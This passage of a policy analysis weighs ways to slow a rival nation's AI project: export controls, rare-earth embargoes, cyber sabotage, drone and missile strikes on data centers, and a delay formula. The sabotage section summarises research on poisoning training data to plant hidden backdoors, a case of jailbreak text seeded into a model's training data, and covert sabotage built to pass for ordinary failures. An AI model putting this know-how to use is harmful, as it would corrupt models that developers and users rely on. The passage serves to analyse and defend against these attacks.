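Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually make China self-sufficient in chips, leaving Washington with nothing to withhold. Chinese companies have little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips while they can buy Nvidia's, but once they can't, Huawei gains a guaranteed market and the money to improve. Tan warns that cloud controls could speed this up, as earlier controls may have done. CNAS adds that China is investing close to $100 billion in chips through a single state fund.

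Beijing's response to the H200 offer counts against part of this argument. When Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing kept pushing companies toward Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran conclude that the sales did not appear to change its course. If China will seek independence either way, selling it chips adds to its compute without preserving much American influence. Restrictions on chipmaking tools also limit what Huawei can do with the money from its new customers, because that money cannot quickly replace an ASML machine.

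But Beijing decided on self-reliance after years of American controls, so its reaction in 2026 doesn't show what it would have done without them. The critics may be right about 2022 but wrong about today. The value of the controls also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. A Chinese chip industry that catches up in ten years will be too late to matter if superintelligence is three years away. If it is 15 years away, the controls may have helped create a competitor that no longer needs foreign chips in the last years before superintelligence arrives.

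Other countries could turn away from American suppliers too. Tan expects the cost of customer checks to encourage some foreign data centers to use Chinese chips, and notes that much of Southeast Asia's new capacity is meant for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years. Those data centers can't easily switch yet, because China has few chips to export. Stan reports that Washington is also threatening import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may secure cooperation for now but also give those governments a reason to want another supplier.

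### China's answer in minerals

Although Beijing can't withhold AI chips from the United States, it can withhold rare earths, metals needed for the powerful magnets in electric motors and many weapons. China makes 93% of the world's supply of these magnets, according to Tan.

China used this advantage in 2025. Washington had extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce. China had therefore forced Washington to suspend a new control without acting against any American AI company. Tan thinks Beijing could use the same pressure again at any moment, and the rule on remote access might prompt it to do so.

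A mineral embargo would do little to stop an American training run already under way, because the chips are in place and the finished data center needs few new magnets. It would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers first, and they would press Washington to compromise. It also has the same weakness as chip denial, because each cutoff by Beijing gives the United States and its allies another reason to pay for their own mines, refineries and magnet factories, even if these take years to build.

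## Cyber sabotage of AI training

A government that can't keep enough chips from a rival can try to sabotage the training done on them. Analysts discuss four targets for cyber sabotage: the training data, the model and its training code, the chips, and the chips' power and cooling. A saboteur can covertly degrade or openly disrupt any of these.

| Target | Covert degradation | Open disruption | How the developer recovers |
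|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that weakens the model or plants a hidden behavior | Loss of the data | Removes the bad text and retrains, or restores a copy |
| Model and code | Errors that lower quality or waste compute | Deleted weights or locked computers | Returns to a saved version |
| Chips | More faults or slower work | Widespread failure | Repairs or replaces them |
| Power and cooling | Brief interruptions that look like accidents | A long outage | Restarts when the supply returns |

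The victim of covert sabotage may spend months looking for a mistake in its own work, whereas an open attack alerts the victim at once, so repairs can start. But a covert saboteur has to limit the damage to what could pass for ordinary bad luck.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. They think states are unlikely to attempt model sabotage yet, because states have mostly sabotaged military technology and critical infrastructure. They expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

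### Why sabotage might be easy

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" and argue that fixing it would take time and effort that developers need to stay competitive. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* describes a "Wild West feeling" among the teams that train and test models, who are under enormous pressure to release new models. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated every American frontier lab, as Gladstone AI's interviewees believed, it may already have some of the access that sabotage requires, although copying files is easier than secretly changing training code.

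Large training runs also fail often without sabotage. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. A saboteur who caused one more interruption each day would have raised the rate by only 13%, giving engineers little reason to suspect a foreign government.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance says the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and so tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) but said its official projects were unaffected. It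 also said online claims that the attack involved 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated (Marketing-Interactive).

If the allegations are true, a single ByteDance intern interfered with a project over two months. A foreign intelligence service could presumably recruit someone with better access. But ByteDance kept developing models, and nothing in its account suggests that the intern set back the company as a whole.

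### Why developers might recover quickly

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that such damage would last. Developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice a problem long before the run ended. They could then return to a version saved before the attack.

Banerjee and Aarne agree about direct tampering with the weights. Developers routinely save snapshots of a model and record its error rate on text held back from training, so a sudden increase is easy to notice. They can also compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to see whether someone has replaced the model with a doctored copy.

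A developer whose training run is sabotaged loses the work done between the attack and its discovery, plus the time it takes to find the fault. Suppose a saboteur damages a model on day 30 of a 90-day run. If engineers notice on day 35, they lose five days plus the time for repairs. If they notice only when the finished model performs poorly, they lose 60 days. A saboteur would prefer the second outcome, but the more an attack harms the model, the sooner someone is likely to notice.

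Saved versions don't help against every attack. If the training data is corrupted, retraining will reproduce the fault until someone finds the bad text, and older versions may already contain it. Saved versions also can't recover compute wasted by a hidden software flaw. If such a flaw slowed the chips by 10%, a 90-day run would take 100 days, and every saved version would look healthy. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks of this kind outside their analysis but consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. Abecassis's argument is therefore strong for attacks that damage the model but weaker for those that only slow its training.

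He also doubts that malware could destroy most of a project's chips. The chips may be of different makes and belong to different companies, and operators who noticed the first failures could save the rest by turning off the power. This argument is more convincing for a country's whole stock of compute than for a single training run, which usually uses thousands of identical chips running the same software. China's stock is fairly varied and includes Huawei's chips and several generations of Nvidia's.

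The historical record supports skepticism about cyber sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* notes that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. Abecassis says he has yet to see any form of sabotage stop AI development in a war game.

### Stuxnet and the 11% figure

The best-known act of cyber sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Its apparent target was Iran's Natanz plant, which uses thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to enrich uranium. Stuxnet made centrifuges run too fast and then too slowly, while turning off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Abecassis writes that it likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

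Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 11.5% of the 8,692 centrifuges the plant had at its peak. Albright and his colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the breakage but called their assessment preliminary.

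Stuxnet may not have been able to reach the other 89%. It attacked only where it found enough motor controllers from two makers, and Iran had bought controllers from several suppliers. Albright and colleagues could not confirm which ones the plant used. The obvious damage occurred in one section with 2,952 centrifuges. If only that section was vulnerable, Stuxnet destroyed about a third of the machines it could reach. This would make the malware more effective than Abecassis suggests, but it would also support his point that varied hardware limits the spread of an attack.

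Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose during the same months, although it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced. The same institute concluded in a 2011 update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, that the attack had delayed the centrifuge program but not the buildup of enriched uranium. Albright and Stricker write in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year.

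About 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, so operators had an innocent explanation for the first losses Stuxnet caused. They were also used to replacing broken machines quickly. A Chinese AI developer would find it harder to replace Nvidia chips than Iran did to replace centrifuges it made itself. An 11% loss at Huawei's Horinger site would amount to about 9,000 H100-equivalents. But the developer could restore its model from a copy and continue training on the remaining chips.

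The malware spread far beyond its apparent target. Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities in return, perhaps with a modified version of the same code. Malware that targets AI chips would carry a similar risk, since Nvidia's chips are common in both China and the United States.

### How much corrupted data it takes

Outsiders can reach training data more easily than the other targets because developers collect much of it from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules.

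Most experiments on corrupted data involve backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a very large model.

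Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage. That goes beyond what Souly and colleagues' experiment showed. They designed their backdoor to stay hidden by leaving the model's normal abilities intact, so a developer whose model had such a backdoor would still have a working model.

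*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment was also limited because the backdoor produced gibberish, which is much simpler than a task such as secretly sending out data, and because the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

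Later experiments give a mixed picture of how well planted behavior survives:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a model with 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, 0.1% of it corrupted. That is about 240 times as much corrupted text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When researchers gave the model 32 tries at each test, the attack succeeded at least once in only 0.2% of tests after the first stage of training, but in 20% to 24% after later stages. The later training therefore brought the behavior out instead of removing it, although this result comes from a single run.
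- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in public discussions could change a model's preferences. When 0.1% of the training text was corrupted, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favored option 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Training the model to follow instructions reduced this shift from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15% of their original shift after the same training.

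Neither experiment was meant to make a model less capable in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) comes closer, with experiments that added gibberish or French text to the training data of models of four sizes and measured how well they could still predict clean text. The harm depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed. But developers watch the same kind of measurement during every run, so they would have a good chance of noticing the damage.

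An outsider who corrupts public data also can't control the result. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the developer's filters may remove the text or the training run may never use it. The saboteur's own country may train on the same data. An insider who can alter the smaller, private datasets used in later training could target the sabotage more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI filter failed to catch corrupted examples even after researchers had given it an exact description of the attack.

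These experiments make hidden manipulation of a frontier model look plausible. They provide little evidence that a rival could stop a project this way.

### A model its owner can't trust

A backdoor could still keep a government from using its own model. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that passes every test but refuses to engage targets with a certain visual marking. Generals who suspected such a flaw might leave the drone in storage. Proving that it has no backdoor may be impossible, since one can stay dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne accept that nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity, so they also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions.

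Lawfare compares the problem to counterintelligence, in which an institution must decide whether to trust someone whose thoughts it can't see. The US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 treats protecting AI models from manipulation as part of national security, according to HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*. IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot program to test leading labs' defenses and look for better ways to prevent hidden tampering.

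Suspicion of sabotage might be enough to delay AI development. If Beijing learned that foreign agents had spent months inside a developer's network, it might order the developer to check its data and retrain the model, even if the agents had changed nothing. A rival could try to cause the same delay by leaking a false report of a breach. Suspicion would work best against the use of a model in weapons, where one hidden flaw could lose a battle. It would do less to stop a company from using the model for research, as long as people could check the results.

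In an intelligence recursion, people would check much less, and a corrupted model might pass its hidden behavior on to its successors. A cautious government would hesitate to start one with a model it didn't trust, but a government that believed it was about to lose the race might go ahead anyway. A saboteur that mainly fears loss of control therefore has a strong reason not to plant hidden behavior in a rival's model, because doing so could help cause the disaster it wants to prevent.

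### What stronger security would change

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that no company can protect AI infrastructure alone and that the government should designate the sector as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne want stricter access controls, tamper-proof logs and programs to detect disloyal employees. Such measures would make sabotage take more resources. Even a powerful state knows of only a limited number of unfixed software flaws, and it may not want to use one up on an attack that sets its rival back a week.

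AI could strengthen the defense further. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded project could use so many AIs to find and fix bugs that even a state's best hackers would struggle to get in. Attackers will have AI too, and the paper does not settle which side will benefit more. But a frontier project can use its newest model before anyone else has access to it. If this head start favors the defense, cyber sabotage would become harder as the project approached superintelligence, which is when a rival would most want to stop it.

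Some supporters of MAIM would rather keep projects vulnerable than leave a rival with missiles as its only option. One of them, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that states should keep their AI projects mutually vulnerable even as technology changes. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting vulnerability without clear limits on what each side may do.

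The case for staying vulnerable depends on a rival choosing force if it is shut out of the network. The rival might instead decide that stopping the project wasn't worth a war, and then strong security would have protected the project. But the defenses that keep saboteurs out also keep spies out, and a rival with less information might be quicker to attack.

Leaving security weak on purpose is also risky, because a flaw that lets a foreign government slow a training run may also let it steal the model weights. The same commenter counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. However, theft also gives more actors access to a dangerous model.

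Developers could focus on defenses that help them recover from attacks, such as frequent snapshots and well-protected backups. These wouldn't hide a project from foreign intelligence services, so they would cause less alarm than secrecy. But a rival that saw the developer undo each attack within days would still have to choose between giving up and using force.

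## Physical attacks on data centers

A government that can't stop an AI project with cyberattacks can still physically attack its data centers. Until recently, this last resort appeared only in strategy papers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. These may have been the first wartime attacks on data centers.

### The strikes in the Gulf

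Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes that began in February. Drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment platforms and other customers lost digital services, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. AWS soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

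Iran then hit AWS's sites again. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* estimated that repairs would take several months, but on September 15 AWS said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). It also can't recover data that customers had stored only at those sites. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas' *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)). AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

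Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site had a role in American military and intelligence operations (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

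Iran's attacks showed that a much weaker military can disable expensive data centers with cheap weapons, even while two stronger air forces are bombing it. The sites were still out of service six months later, whereas a developer can often undo cyber sabotage by restoring a saved version of its model.

Iran's strikes provide much less evidence about whether attacks could stop a frontier AI project. They hit commercial cloud sites in third countries, and no frontier developer is known to have lost a training run. The damage also didn't cripple Amazon, which has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to Haranas. Iran wanted to punish the United States and the countries that host American forces, not to slow anyone's AI research.

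Construction in the region has continued, and if Iran hoped to scare investors away from Gulf data centers, it had not succeeded by September 2026. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that month that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was going ahead after its builders took steps to protect workers at the height of the war. The Saudi company Humain said its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule.

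Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that an accident in one leaves the others running. In Bahrain the damage covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). If each of three zones has an independent 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because an enemy that can hit one zone can probably hit the other two as well. A frontier AI developer that wants its model to survive an attack therefore needs a copy much farther away than another zone in the same region.

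### What it would take to protect a site

According to Vogt and Kollars, data centers are attractive targets because they are large, expensive, impossible to move, and dependent on outside supplies of power and water. Attacking one also harms every organization that relies on it. Developers are now concentrating more computing power in single places, with plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 9-gigawatt site in Utah. Vogt and Kollars expect that much of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen such campuses.

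Owners can harden a site, but each method leaves a gap.

| Protection | What it helps against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Blast-resistant concrete | Small drones and debris | The building, if the weapon is heavy enough |
| Jamming and interceptors | A limited number of drones or missiles | The site, once an attack overwhelms the defenses |
| Backup power and cooling | Damage to outside supplies | The chips |
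| Building underground | Most conventional weapons | Connections to the surface |
| Spreading out | Losing everything in one attack | Each individual site |

Brookings warns that even costly defenses may not be reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones. Burial protects the chips best, but an underground data center still needs electricity and cooling, so some of its equipment remains near the surface. By hitting this equipment, an attacker might shut the data center down for weeks without damaging the chips, though the Gulf sites have suffered much longer delays.

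Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rivals, regard burying data centers as impractical. They claim that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The largest data centers now take nearly two years to build, so by their estimate an underground one would take six to ten. It would be of little use to a government that expected superintelligence within five years.

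The cost claim is less impressive than it sounds, because very large data centers already cost that much above ground. Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion for its first gigawatt, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion above ground. Much of the money goes on chips, which cost the same underground. If the building and its equipment made up a third of the price and burial tripled that part, the total would rise by two-thirds, from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

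An extra $100 billion to bury five gigawatts of compute is a lot of money, but perhaps not enough to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP and more than six times the extra expense of burial. China would find the expense harder to bear, although it also has far less compute to bury. Time looks like a more serious obstacle than money for both countries.

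The Emirates' response to the strikes is consistent with this. Reuters' sources said that the campus, originally a single site of 26 square kilometers, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some of it underground and the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection from aerial attack. The Emirates therefore appear willing to pay to bury parts of the project but unwilling to delay all of it to do so. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable, which would have been the best available test of Hendrycks and colleagues' figures. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned.

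Existing caves and mines could save some digging. Data centers already operate in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, but a frontier training site needs far more power and cooling than most of them can supply. Excavating a new site would reveal a state's intentions years before the work was finished, and a rival might strike in that time.

### The coverage problem

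Spreading a project across many sites may protect it better than reinforcing its buildings with concrete. A single data center is easy to destroy, but a project that uses many of them will survive in part. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, it would have a 35% chance of destroying all the sites of a ten-site project and a 12% chance with 20 sites. These figures apply only if the attacker knows where every site is, and outsiders can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

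Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000, would account for about 4% of them. The United States would have to destroy about 12 sites of that size to remove half of China's compute. China would find it harder to do the same to the United States, which has about seven times as much compute.

Nuclear programs have been easier to find and attack than advanced AI would be. According to *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a nuclear program needs enrichment facilities and leaves radiological traces, while AI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. This slightly overstates the difference for frontier training, since far fewer sites can host the largest conventional runs. But the number of large sites is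 growing, and AI has no equivalent of the single enrichment plant whose loss would set a country back by years.

An attacker could delay a training run by destroying only part of a developer's compute. If the developer loses a fraction *f* of its compute at the start and continues on the rest, a run that would have taken *T* days takes *T* / (1 − *f*) days. Losing half the chips would stretch a 90-day run to 180 days, and losing 90% would stretch it to 900. If the attack came partway through, a snapshot stored elsewhere would preserve the progress already made. The developer could also shorten the delay by taking over chips from other users, especially if the government helped.

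The formula underestimates how much an attack would set back a developer whose chips are all in one place. Conventional training needs thousands of closely connected chips, and if only one site in the country is large enough, losing it stops the run until engineers find or build another. Spreading the chips across several sites solves this only if distributed training works at the frontier, which nobody has yet shown. A developer might therefore have to choose between training efficiently at a vulnerable site and training more slowly at many safer ones. A credible threat could slow a project this way even before an attack.

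If the United States bombed a Malaysian data center where a Chinese developer rented chips, it would be attacking Malaysia. It would have little need for a strike, since a cooperative provider can cut off a customer within hours. Strikes would help only against chips that Washington can't reach through suppliers or the law, and most of those are in China.

Beijing has less legal control over American projects abroad, but it can apply pressure in other ways. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly. They think that in a wider regional war, China might press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access to the data centers in Johor, next to Singapore.

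### Striking a nuclear-armed state

Iran attacked countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it was already at war with their most powerful partner, so its drone strikes did not start a new war. An American missile strike on a data center in Inner Mongolia would start one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the basic restraint of the Cold War, in which either superpower could expect to be destroyed in a second strike if it attacked the other. China did not yet have a bomb when Washington considered crippling its nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it could now retaliate against American cities.

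The Chinese government probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over one data center. It could strike an American data center in return, and Washington would then have to decide whether to stop there. If the first strike had destroyed only 4% of China's compute, Washington would have risked war for very little and would have a strong reason to strike again. A campaign large enough to matter would look more like the start of a general war than a limited warning. Vogt and Kollars conclude that being located in the United States or China gives a data center some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

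Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has nonetheless urged Washington to think the option through. His *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes asks what the two governments would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting when it will arrive.

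One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. The options would include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, possibly before China had finished the system. At an event in early September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Agencies would also have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, while weighing the risk of general war. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI more closely, holding AI talks with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

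Stokes accepts that conventional bombs could destroy data centers but calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com. Bombing would be a step that neither country has taken in their rivalry over AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Ranking sabotage as less dangerous than strikes is reasonable for an attack confined to a developer's computers, but less so for one that cuts off power to a city.

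Critics mainly objected to basing strikes on a forecast. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that attacking Chinese data centers over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. Wilkins was scornful, and the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure.

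Much of this criticism treats a call for an exercise as a call for an attack. Officials who worked through the scenario might well conclude that strikes would fail, which would be better to learn before a crisis than during one. But the critics' central point still holds, and some of Stokes's own findings support it. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might fail. He also warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. A president could therefore be asked to risk nuclear war over a system that intelligence agencies were not sure existed and that might not change the balance of power even if it did.

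Planning strikes in public also gives the target a chance to prepare. Guancha's readers learned that a former American official wanted the Pentagon to study strikes on Chinese data centers. Chinese planners have presumably noticed too, and they can disperse their data centers, as the Emirates did. Some advocates of an international AI treaty would also accept strikes to enforce it. They would have to solve the same problem if the violator had nuclear weapons.

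### Civilians and remote sites

Most people who depend on a data center have nothing to do with a frontier project. In the Gulf, customers of banks and payment companies were affected by the strikes within hours. An attack on Stargate UAE could affect far more people, since its American partner Oracle expects it to have the capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. As a country relies more on AI, an attack on its compute becomes more like an attack on its hospitals and power plants.

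Hendrycks and colleagues propose building AI data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and put the victim's government under less pressure to retaliate massively. Remote sites would be only a minor drawback for training. Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than answering users' questions does, because users want quick replies. Vogt and Kollars report that developers already plan to put 67% of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

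Building a data center far from cities protects city residents if it is attacked, but it does not protect the data center's users. If a bank stores its records at a remote site, or a hospital runs its software there, an attack on that site harms them as much as an attack on one downtown would. To protect users as well, developers would have to keep AI training and customer services in separate data centers, or be able to move the services elsewhere immediately. Developers have a financial reason not to separate the two, because chips that finish a training run can then earn money by serving customers.

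Remote siting could also make an attack more tempting, because a leader who would never bomb a data center in a suburb might approve a strike on one in the desert. Supporters of MAIM would see this as an advantage, since a threat is more believable if carrying it out would not kill thousands of people, but anyone who thinks a strike on a nuclear power is likely to escalate should see it as a drawback. Placing data centers in cities to discourage attack would be worse, because it would use the residents as shields.

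The choice of remote region also matters. Developers plan a 7.2-gigawatt campus in Montana, a sparsely populated state that houses some of America's land-based nuclear missiles. If conventional missiles were heading for the campus, American officers might have only minutes to judge whether the target was the data center or the nuclear force.

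## Delay or halt: what each measure does to a determined project

A determined project that loses chips will try to replace them, while its researchers keep finding ways to manage with fewer. The delay from an attack or embargo depends on how much the project loses and how fast it grows afterwards. A simple formula can illustrate this only roughly, since no frontier project is known to have suffered a large loss of this kind.

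### A formula for delay

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the computation, its effective compute doubles without new chips.

Suppose a project loses a fraction *f* of its effective compute, and the rest then grows by a factor *g* each year. After *T* years it has (1 − *f*) × *g*ᵀ of the original amount. It is back where it started when this equals 1, so

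*T* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

For example, a project that loses 90% and then triples every year is back to 30% after one year, 90% after two years and its old level after about 2.1 years. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will also reach every later goal about 2.1 years late.

### How fast projects grow

The growth factor *g* is chip growth multiplied by efficiency growth. Chip growth is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth in a year as of November 2026. Leading companies have grown faster. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year.

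Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply a gain of about three- to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate, but for matching an ability that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

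*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better methods account for only about a threefold fall a year, and competition and cheaper hardware also contribute.

| Yearly growth (*g*) | What it could represent | Lose 50% | Lose 90% | Lose 99% | Yearly loss that cancels growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow progress in methods, no new chips | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 67% |
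| 10 | Slow progress in methods, chips tripling | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 90% |
| 26 | Methods improving tenfold, chips growing 2.6-fold | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 96% |

### What a halt would take

A project that keeps growing will make up any single loss, however large. To halt the project, its rivals have to hold *g* at or below 1. An embargo alone doesn't do that, because better methods can still triple the project's effective compute every year.

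The rivals could offset this by destroying two-thirds of the project's remaining chips each year, which would leave it with about 4% of its original chips after three years. But the attackers would have to find their targets again each time, while the owner spread out the remaining chips. There are already many targets. In September 2026, the 86 data centers on Epoch AI's list held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or about half a percent each on average.

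A government could instead try to slow research on methods, which is the hardest part to control from outside. Taking away chips would help a little, since researchers need compute to test ideas. To slow the research further, the government would probably have to get the rival to restrict it.

Delaney counts Chinese attacks on American AI as serious only if they would cause a delay of at least six months. Even that delay requires a large attack. By the formula, attackers would have to remove 42% of a project's compute if that compute was growing threefold a year, and 68% if it was growing tenfold.

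Repeated sabotage can also slow a project without halting it. In the tabletop exercises described by MIRI's David Abecassis, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. In the formula, the sabotage reduced *g* but left it above 1.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats growth as independent of the loss, which is probably too optimistic about the victim. Some methods work better at larger scale. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A project with few chips left may therefore gain less from its next idea than it would have before the attack.

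On the other hand, the formula can overestimate the delay if suppliers keep delivering. A project that triples its stock of chips each year adds twice its existing stock annually. If it lost 90% of its chips and deliveries continued at that rate, it could replace them in less than six months. But it would need somewhere to put them, and a large data center takes nearly two years to build. Destroying buildings and power equipment along with the chips can therefore cause a longer delay than destroying the chips alone.

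The formula also leaves out chips that a government could take from other users. Suppose a project uses a fifth of a country's compute, and an attack destroys half of the project's chips and half of everyone else's. If the government gives the project all the remaining chips, the project will have two and a half times as many as before the attack. The losses would fall on other companies and their customers. For a project with full state support, *f* should therefore measure the loss to the whole country.

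A project can regain its old level and still be behind its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a project takes two years to recover, a model that was at the frontier before the disruption may be ordinary by then.

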